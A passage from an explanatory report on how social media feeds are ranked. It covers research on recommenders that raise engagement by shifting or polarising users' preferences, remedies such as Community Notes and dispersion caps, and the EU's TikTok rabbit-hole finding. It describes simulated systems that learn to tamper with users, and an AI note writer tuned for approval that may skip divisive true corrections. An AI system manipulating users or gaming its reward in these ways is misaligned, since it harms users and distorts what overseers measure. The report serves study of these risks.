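One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener plays ten songs in a row after starting on the singer and four after starting on calm music. A service that maximises listening will offer the singer until the listener refuses more than 60% of the time, because the singer then averages fewer than four songs per offer (0.4 × 10). With each refusal, the listener gives up some enjoyment now for a reward that comes later.

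Shirali proves that such users succeed only if they plan far enough ahead, and that otherwise the system steers them. Even a small extra signal, such as a button that takes a little effort to press, can make this much easier. The model has not been fitted to real users, but it gives a reason not to treat continued use of a feed as proof that people are happy with it.

### When a system gains by changing its users

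A preference shift occurs when what a recommender shows a user changes what that user wants. Some shifts are welcome, as when a feed introduces someone to astronomy. Safety researchers worry about systems that earn more by causing shifts, whether or not the user would welcome them.

Suppose a feed shows one post in each of five periods. A calm post always earns 0.5 points of engagement. The first provocative post earns 0.4, but it changes the user so that later provocative posts earn 0.8.

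| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Provocative posts | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

A ranker that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and picks the calm post. The user stays the same, so the ranker makes the same choice every time. A ranker that looks five steps ahead compares 2.5 with 3.6 and picks provocative posts. Two steps would be enough, since 0.4 + 0.8 is more than 0.5 + 0.5.

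However, the short-sighted ranker is not entirely safe. If the user happens to see a provocative post, perhaps because a friend shared it, the next comparison is between 0.5 and 0.8. From then on, the ranker picks provocative posts, even though it does not plan ahead.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a system can start to act on such opportunities. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. For example, a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it.

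Researchers built small tests to check whether a system trained to care only about the present behaves that way. In one, a system repeatedly chose between two moves, one of which gained half a point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. A system trained to care only about the present should always take the half point, and with ordinary training it did.

The researchers then added an outer layer of training. It ran many copies of the system, periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best, and varied their settings. Many of these systems gave up the half point to do better later, although the reward had not changed.

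A simulated news recommender behaved similarly. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer layer, the system predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Krueger and colleagues had designed the simulation to allow these changes, so their finding is that the training method increased them.

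They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy of the system between separate groups of users so that it can't benefit from changes it made earlier. This largely worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

This problem could arise even though X's ranker scores each post separately, because platforms also run experiments on different versions of their algorithms and keep those that bring users back. Such an experiment may last for weeks, so it could select a version that brings users back by changing them, even if the model itself is optimized only one step ahead. This kind of selection resembles the outer layer in Krueger and colleagues' work, although they did not study platform experiments.

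In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied systems designed to plan ahead. They define user tampering as manipulating people's opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. They say a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what people want.

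In their simulation, a recommender suggested 30 articles to each user, drawn from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Of the five kinds of user, a strongly left-wing one, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later. The researchers based this heavily simplified rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views had increased polarisation.

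The system learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session estimating their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and this strengthened their preference for the left. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but it showed centrists what they already liked because it had no useful way to change their preferences. The system also used this strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

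A much simpler recommender with no strategy for polarising users did about as well. It picked sources at random for the first ten suggestions, then stayed with whichever had received the most clicks per suggestion. In this simulation, at least, avoiding tampering would have reduced the recommender's performance only slightly.

### Estimating and penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to check for such effects before releasing a recommender. It has four steps:

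1. Train a model of users on records of what earlier recommenders showed them and what they chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule that links preferences to choices. The model learns to infer preferences that would explain the choices in the records.
2. Simulate what would happen under the new recommender. The model predicts a choice, updates its estimate of what the person wants, and repeats the process.
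3. Compare the result with changes that seem fairly safe. One baseline is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which Carroll and colleagues use as an approximation to having no recommender.
4. Train the recommender on a new objective. It still earns points for engagement, but it also earns points according to how much the same items would have appealed to the person under each baseline.

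The penalty comes from the fourth step, because an item that appeals only to someone the system has already changed scores low on the two added terms.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the average results when the system was given complete information about how the users behaved.

| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to original preferences | Appeal under random recommendations |
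|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by showing items that its users would not have liked at the start. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement was almost 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term system and about 7.5% lower than with the unpenalised one-step system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company would probably notice a drop of almost 30%.

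The method also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model of users, which is all a real platform would have. The penalised system again stayed much closer to the baselines.

The size of the penalty can determine which posts score higher. In the five-period example, an unchanged user would give provocative posts 0.4 each time, or 2.0 in total. If we assume that random recommendations would not have changed the user either, both baselines give the same figure. With equal weights, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, provocative posts score 3.6 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 7.6, still slightly more than calm posts, which score 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Calm posts score higher only if the two added terms have a combined weight above 2.2, so someone has to decide how much engagement to give up.

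The baselines are also open to dispute. Few people would consider a random feed natural, and a penalty for moving away from it could make the system less likely to introduce someone to astronomy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem. If a person becomes interested in politics on their own, a system tied to an old model of that person will keep withholding political articles.

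### What is known about real platforms

The systems in these simulations had an incentive to change their users because the researchers designed them that way. Facebook and YouTube have used reinforcement learning in recommendation, so real systems may face similar incentives. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The audits of Twitter and X don't measure it either, because they did not track how people's preferences changed over time.

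There is better evidence that live systems learn from behaviour they helped to cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender adapting, partly because the mix of categories in people's feeds had changed. The result confirms part of the feedback loop, but it doesn't show that the system planned the change. The recommender may have discovered interests that people already had.

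Results on political opinions give less cause for alarm. In naturalistic experiments on YouTube, Liu, Hu and colleagues found that brief exposure to filter-bubble recommendations, which mostly match a person's existing views, caused little polarisation, though slower effects remain possible (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani describe the evidence for these phenomena as mixed and note that almost every paper seems to define them differently.

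A platform could look for tampering in its own records. In both the five-period example and the political simulation, the system's recommendations got low engagement for a while, then higher engagement from the same person later. That pattern alone would not prove tampering, because systems also show people unfamiliar items to learn what they like. The platform would need to compare these users with similar people whose recommender planned only one step ahead. A much larger shift in tastes under the long-term system would be a strong reason to investigate it.

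### Before changing a feed

A platform should be able to answer four questions before it chooses a remedy.

- Which harm? "The feed is divisive" is too vague to test. "People think worse of the other party after reading the political posts in their first ten" is something a researcher can measure. For the grieving teenager, the suspected harm might be that long runs of sad videos worsen the teenager's mood.
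- Which users? Averages can hide the problem. Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but disliked its political choices, and the mismatch on X was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. A study of grief videos should look separately at teenagers who have recently watched several, since they may be too few to affect the average for everyone under 18.
- Which measure? Watch time can show that the teenager kept watching, but not whether the videos helped. The platform could ask whether the teenager wants more of them and, separately, how the teenager has been feeling. If it suspects a preference shift, it also needs answers from before the run of videos began.
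- Which comparison? A newest-first feed helps to separate the effect of ranking from the choice of accounts to follow. To study changes to an algorithm over time, a platform can keep some users on an old version. Netflix did this in an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers, described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which compared a frozen algorithm with the continually updated one for 60 days. That experiment was about which titles people watched, but the same design could track mood or tastes. It would miss any harm that both versions cause, so for the teenager's feed the platform would also need a group that sees fewer sad videos in a row.

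## Changing what the ranking system rewards

The insult about heat pumps outranked the explainer because the formula gave one comment the same weight as 15 likes. A platform can change this result by adjusting the weights, adding a term for something other than engagement, or ranking posts by a different principle.

Companies run most of the experiments on such changes and publish few of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses a day-long workshop, public statements and leaked documents to summarize what platforms have learned. The workshop's 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. Much of what the paper reports comes from private tests, so outsiders can't check all of it.

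### New weights for the same actions

Changing the weights takes little work, since the platform already has the predictions. Facebook did this in 2018, when it adopted an objective called "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted to favour exchanges between people, such as comments, over passive viewing.

The benefits to users were small. Facebook compared people who had the new ranking with a group that kept the old one. The number who reported the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. In 2021, Facebook removed all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

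In the heat pump example, removing the comment term leaves the explainer with a score of 0.10 and the insult with 0.05, so the explainer ranks higher on likes alone. But the same change would also lower the ranking of a friend's request for advice about a new job, where the author wants comments. A platform can avoid this by using different weights for different subjects, as two other platforms at the workshop did for civic and health content. It then needs a classifier to identify political posts, and a post about heat pumps could reasonably be classified as political or not.

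A platform can also give more weight to signs of dislike. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but it still trained a model to predict dislikes from signals such as a tap on the X in the corner of a post. When it added these predictions to the ranking, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

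Finding the right weights is much harder than changing them. A platform can test only a few combinations, because each test needs many users and a long time. If it relies on old records instead, it can't easily separate the effect of the posts from differences between the people who saw them. Creators also adapt to what they think the algorithm rewards. Moehring and colleagues note that some therefore ask their followers to like a post or send a message, which makes those actions less informative.

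### Predicted survey answers

Suppose the platform asks a random sample of readers whether a post was worthwhile some hours after they read it. It trains a model on their answers to predict the probability that a given reader would later call a post worthwhile, and adds 20 times that probability to the post's ranking score. The model predicts 0.05 for the explainer and 0.01 for the insult.

- Explainer: 0.25 + (20 × 0.05) = 1.25
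- Insult: 0.65 + (20 × 0.01) = 0.85

The order reverses, even though the insult still has more predicted comments. But the explainer leads only if the survey term's weight is above 10. A product team could also undo the change without changing that weight, by doubling the comment weight to 30. The insult would then lead again, by 1.45 to 1.40.

Gaming the survey could have the same effect. The insult would regain first place if its supporters raised its predicted probability from 0.01 to more than 0.03. Manipulating the survey is harder than organising a wave of likes, because the platform chooses whom to ask. Cunningham and colleagues consider random sampling an advantage of surveys, since a small number of very active people produce most engagement. But people writing posts could still work out what the model associates with worthwhile posts and imitate it.

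A company can steer survey results by how it words the questions. Workshop participants had often found that people gave quite different answers when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below four. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues write that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. The platform can then present its own judgement as that of its users.

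The predictions can also be inaccurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Such a model can improve a feed on average and still misjudge many individual posts. In the example, the two posts would tie if the model gave the explainer 0.03 instead of 0.05.

Still, there is some evidence that surveys help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which combining survey and engagement signals satisfied users more than using engagement signals alone.

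Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used such surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which published *Better Feeds*, found in a separate commentary that the practice was far from widespread. The workshop may have attracted companies that were unusually interested in the subject.

### Return visits and quality scores

A platform could also judge its feed by retention, or whether people keep coming back. A return visit may be a better sign of satisfaction than another minute of scrolling, because the person has had time away from the feed. Moehring and colleagues list long-term retention among the clearer signals of what users value.

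Platforms can't easily credit a return visit next month to one post today, so they mostly use retention to choose weights and judge changes. Workshop participants had found that longer and more deliberate actions, such as saving a post or writing a long comment, tended to be the most valuable for retention. In 2012, YouTube began optimising for watch time as well as clicks. It reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

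However, a company that cares about retention still has a reason to rank by engagement. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People may also return out of habit while wishing they didn't. And if the system plans for return visits, it has the incentive described earlier to change what users want.

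Moehring and colleagues prefer a broader goal, "long-term user value", which they would make the default for minors. They define it as outcomes that fit people's considered preferences and aspirations. Each platform would have to choose how to measure it, for example with surveys or quality scores.

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. It may measure how informative the post is, or how likely it is to be spam. Paid raters score some posts, and platforms train classifiers on those ratings to score the rest. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice.

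Quality terms often reduce engagement at first. Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments in which the longer-term result was the reverse.

| Experiment | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Within three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group |
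| Facebook removed many quality terms for a random group of users | Posts viewed were up about 0.4% after one month | After two years, the group was less active overall |

Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a test of that length would probably have favoured the lower-quality feed. The people who run the tests may also have reasons to prefer a quick result. Tom Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement.

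Quality scores may also explain why chronological feeds can show people more untrustworthy content. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content people saw by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual feeds used quality scores as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological feeds lost some of that protection.

Some classifiers score the tone of a post. Perspective, a tool made by Google's Jigsaw unit, rates text for qualities such as curiosity, compassion, insult and moral outrage. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested one feed that used the average score for the good qualities minus the average for the bad ones. Such a score would probably demote the insult about heat pumps before any readers complained.

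A quality score can reward a polite lie and penalize a justified complaint. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which platforms mistook posts for hate speech when people from minority groups repeated racist language to call it out. Because a post's quality score is the same for every user, such an error affects the post's whole audience.

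### Ranking by declared values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose letting users decide which values their feeds should promote. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to want this, which is that social pressure and addiction, as well as impulse, can shape the choices a feed learns from.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built their system for X. It uses the same 19 values as the study by Epstein and colleagues, which come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and include power and the preservation of nature. The system ranks posts in three steps:

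1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6.
2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, where a negative weight means "show me less of this".
3. The system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. It puts the highest totals first and keeps X's original order for ties.

Suppose someone gives the preservation of nature a weight of 1, power a weight of −1, and everything else 0. If the explainer scores 4 for nature and the insult scores 3 for power, their totals are 4 and −3.

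The researchers checked the model against 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. On average, its scores were 0.95 points from the human consensus, while an individual person's were 1.07 points away. The scale gives a 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that contradict it. A photo of a sandwich and a rant against nature reserves would both score 0 for nature, so the nature slider can't rank the rant below the photo.

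In March 2025, the researchers tested the system on 141 American users of X. A browser extension collected posts from each person's own feed, about 270 for each trial, and a questionnaire identified the values that mattered most to that person. Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side. One used X's order and the other ranked the posts by one of the person's top values. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did well with caring (89.7%) but could not recognise a feed ranked by "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people (47.1%).

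In a second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and others all 19. People who changed a single value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time. Those who changed more than one recognised theirs 61.5% of the time, and this rate did not fall much further as they changed more values.

For the 47 people who could use every slider, the new order was almost uncorrelated with X's (0.06 on average). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation of about zero. The recognition tests are better evidence that the sliders had a meaningful effect.

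Neither experiment tested whether people were happier with the new feeds or would keep using them. A person can value tradition without wanting to read 20 posts about it. The slider settings correlated only moderately with people's questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), so a platform shouldn't assume that someone's values show what they want to read.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

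If everyone ranks posts by their own values, political opponents may see even less of what they could agree on. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a system that adds context to misleading posts on X. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The bridging algorithm decides which notes everyone can see, but it does not rank the posts themselves.

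The pilot version of Community Notes displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) explain that this was vulnerable to partisanship, because contributors tended to approve of notes by people on their own side. X adopted the bridging algorithm to reduce the problem.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, 80 from one political side and 20 from the other.

| | Larger side (80) | Smaller side (20) | All raters | Average of the two sides |
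|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 approve (95%) | 2 approve (10%) | 78% | 52.5% |
| Note B | 56 approve (70%) | 14 approve (70%) | 70% | 70% |

Note A wins a simple vote because the larger side likes it so much. If each side counts equally, note B wins easily.

This average illustrates the idea and is not the algorithm itself. X does not sort raters into two camps. Its algorithm looks for numbers that best reproduce all the ratings people have given, using this formula:

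predicted rating = overall mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater tendency accounts for people who rate every note generously or harshly. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. If the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a better rating. The algorithm learns these numbers from the pattern of ratings, but in practice they follow politics closely. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that negative viewpoints correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

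Only the note quality term counts towards displaying the note. To see why this helps, give the 80 raters a viewpoint of +1 and the 20 raters a viewpoint of −1. Let the overall mean be 0.5 and ignore rater tendencies. Note A then fits the ratings if it has a quality of 0.025 and a viewpoint of 0.425:

- Larger side: 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.425 = 0.95
- Smaller side: 0.5 + 0.025 − 0.425 = 0.10

Both sides approve of note B at a rate of 0.70, so its fitted viewpoint is 0 and its fitted quality is 0.20. The formula attributes most of note A's popularity to political agreement and little to quality.

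The real algorithm also pulls every note's quality score towards zero, and only a good number of favourable ratings can overcome that pull. A note rated by only three people therefore stays hidden, even if all three love it. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the system's own team.

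Agreement across a divide often coincides with truth but doesn't guarantee it. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. The bigger problem is that some accurate notes never appear because one side won't approve them. The research organisation ISD, in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), warns that requiring consensus may leave the system unable to deal with controversial content, where corrections could matter most.

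Platforms can also rank ordinary posts or comments by the same principle. In 2020, an internal Facebook study found that comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to have much higher quality than those that engaged a uniform one. The non-profit platform Sparkable gives more visibility to posts rated highly by users who have disagreed before. In 2023, the video platform Dailymotion announced a looser approach, a feed that adds videos with different opinions on subjects the viewer enjoys but doesn't require both sides to approve of them.

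Large platforms have mostly limited bridging to notes. Some experimental evidence supports using it more widely. Stray and colleagues found that a set of alternative feeds, most of which used some form of bridging, slightly reduced hostility between political sides.

### What the notes achieve

A visible note substantially slows the spread of a misleading post. Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), estimated how each post would have spread without its note and compared that estimate with its actual spread. Reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared, and views, likes and replies also fell. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Chuai and colleagues that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

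But notes tend to arrive late. ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, and posts get most of their views in the first few hours. *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a paper on how X selects notes, cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement.

Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note. If a note appears after 800 of them and cuts the remaining 200 by 46%, it prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total. If it appears after the first 200, it prevents 368. *Needs More Ratings* reports that introducing Community Notes produced only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation, and late notes may be part of the reason.

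Fortune (2025) reported on a study of 1.76 million notes proposed on X from January 2021 to March 2025, which found that more than 90% of them never appeared. Some of those notes were surely wrong, unnecessary or duplicates, so this is not a failure rate. A more informative figure, also cited in *Needs More Ratings*, is that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any, though some of those posts may not have needed correcting either.

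Coverage also seems to be poor on Instagram, where Meta has introduced its own version. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. One website's list may not be typical, but it contains posts that professionals thought worth correcting.

### Notes written by AI

X now lets outside developers and its own staff use AI to write notes, partly to reduce the delay. The first AI writer started in September 2025. Volunteers still rate the notes, and the same algorithm selects which ones to show.

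R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that in the first seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. About 18% of these reached the "helpful" status that makes a note public, more than double the rate for notes by people. The AI writers' share then grew quickly. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

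Most of this output comes from X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of the Grok language model. It wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, and needed only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, though other changes on X may have contributed.

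The process still takes time, because AI writers receive posts only after users have requested a note or shown other signs of doubt, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. In the largest pool available to the writers, half the posts were already more than three hours old. For the posts with the strongest demand for a note, the median age was about ten hours. Volunteers then have to rate what the AI writes.

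Comparing success rates can be misleading because X gives AI writers a larger daily quota if more of their notes succeed, which encourages them to avoid difficult posts. For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts.

13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human ones, but people had usually written their notes earlier, which gave volunteers more time to rate them. Li and Bakker found that politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the researchers counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had higher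 helpfulness scores but were not significantly more likely to become public.

One well-designed AI note writer may not represent the rest. The Columbia Journalism Review concludes that AI notes are not obviously better or worse than human ones, and that their quality depends heavily on how developers build each bot.

AI writers also bring back the problem of choosing an objective. X tunes the Community Writer to produce as many approved notes as possible. It discards drafts that are unlikely to win approval and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers' time but also rewards the system for avoiding true corrections that would divide them.

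Human writers can still fill some of the gaps. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a public note had no AI-proposed note, and Miller and colleagues say that people often do better on subjects that move fast or need nuance. X has also tried combining the two in "collaborative notes", which a language model drafts and revises in response to volunteers' feedback (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

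Renée DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Volunteers can reject the notes these accounts write, and X has published the Community Writer's code. But X created the system so that users would decide which posts needed context, and its own software now makes many of those choices before any volunteer sees a note.

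## Stopping repeated exposure to harmful material

The grieving 15-year-old's feed may be full of truthful, kindly meant videos about death. If these videos do harm, they do it through repetition. Community notes can correct false videos and quality scores can lower the rank of hostile ones, but neither would do much for this teenager.

A rabbit hole is a run of similar recommendations that grows because the system responds to each view by recommending more of the same. The videos sometimes become more extreme, as Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, but a rabbit hole can also consist of fifty gentle videos about death.

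### How lawful videos become a rabbit hole

The process has four steps, and the last leads back to the second:

1. The feed shows the teenager a mixture of videos, including a few about grief.
2. The teenager watches those for longer than the others.
3. The system treats the extra seconds as interest in the subject and picks more videos like them.
4. The next batch contains more grief videos, so the teenager spends more time on them, and the system collects more evidence of the same interest.

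This can add up quickly. Suppose the feed delivers videos in batches of 50, and grief's share of each batch matches its share of the teenager's viewing time in the previous one. The first batch has 5 grief videos and 45 others. The teenager watches each grief video for 30 seconds and each of the others for 15, so grief takes up 150 of the 825 seconds, or 18%. Grief videos therefore make up 18% of the second batch, 31% of the third and 78% of the sixth.

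The teenager's tastes do not change during this time, since the teenager still watches each grief video for 30 seconds. A rabbit hole can therefore form even if the user's preferences stay the same and the system does not plan ahead, though a change in either could make it worse.

Real ranking systems use many more signals, and a real teenager might get bored, but the process can still be fast. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes research by Amnesty International, a human rights organisation. In some cases, TikTok's feed took a child's account from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Young people and bereaved parents also told Amnesty that the feed had worsened teenagers' depression and self-harm. Their testimony is a good reason to investigate, but we can't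 use it to separate the effect of the feed from that of an illness the teenager already had.

Removing videos cannot solve the problem of repeated exposure, because moderators and filters judge each video separately, and the twentieth grief video someone sees may break no more rules than the first. Banning the whole subject would delete tributes to dead relatives and advice from bereavement charities. It would also take these videos away from people who see one a month and are glad of it. A better rule must account for what each viewer has already seen.

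### Tools that break the run

The most direct remedy is dispersion, a rule that spaces out or limits similar items in a feed. In the example, a cap of 20% on grief videos would have this effect:

| Grief videos as a share of each batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% |
| Cap of 20% | 10% | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Over these 300 videos, the teenager sees about 54 on grief with the cap and 124 without it. Those that remain are useful if the teenager finds comfort in them.

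However, the cap does not change what the system has learned. When a batch contains 10 grief videos and 40 others, the grief videos still take up a third of the viewing time. If the platform later removes the cap, their share rises to 33% in the next batch, then 50%, then 67%.

A cap alone would allow all ten grief videos to appear in a row. Requiring at least four other videos between any two of them would prevent this while allowing roughly the same share. The platform also has to decide which subjects to group together, because separate 20% caps on grief, loneliness and body image would let the three fill 60% of the feed. For someone who watches 500 videos a day, 20% is still 100 videos, so the heaviest users may need a limit on the number as well as the share.

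TikTok uses dispersion for what it calls "Concentrated Content", themes that its rules allow but that may become a problem when someone sees them repeatedly. According to Isola, the company's 2025 risk assessment does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

A feed reset clears the history behind the recommendations, so the user starts again with a general feed. But if that feed also contains 10% grief videos and the teenager watches them as before, the share is back at 78% five batches later.

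The effect of the "not interested" button can wear off even sooner. Suppose a tap halves the weight of grief relative to everything else, but only once. If a teenager taps the button during the fourth batch, grief makes up 47% of the fifth batch instead of 64%, then reaches 64% in the sixth. The tap delays the increase by one batch because the teenager's viewing time keeps raising the weight of grief.

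Break reminders and daily time limits reduce how much a person watches, whatever the subject, but few young people use them. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) examined internal company data made public through American lawsuits and found that adoption among minors of screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls was often below 2%. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional break feature. At TikTok, managers at first required that new screen-time tools cut use by no more than 5%.

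Finally, a platform can give less weight to viewing time, which starts the loop, and more to explicit signals such as likes. In the example, a feed that ignored viewing time would keep grief at 10%. The loop could still start through likes if the teenager liked grief videos more often than other videos. A person with an eating disorder might also sincerely ask for weight-loss videos, so a platform that relies on explicit signals would still need dispersion for some subjects.

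### The European Commission's finding against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA because of its rabbit holes. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system.

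According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content, much as in the example. The Commission's full press release, which Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes at length, adds that the system treats repeated views of potentially triggering videos as "positive signs of interest".

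Investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials cited "what I eat in a day" videos and videos from the SkinnyTok trend, which can look harmless individually. They stressed that the case was not about removing content.

The Commission spent two and a half years developing its investigation methods. It obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and studied about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible, because testers can observe a rabbit hole in the feed itself. They can watch sad videos on an account, press a control and count the sad videos that follow. But the Commission keeps its specific test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outside researchers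 from repeating the tests.

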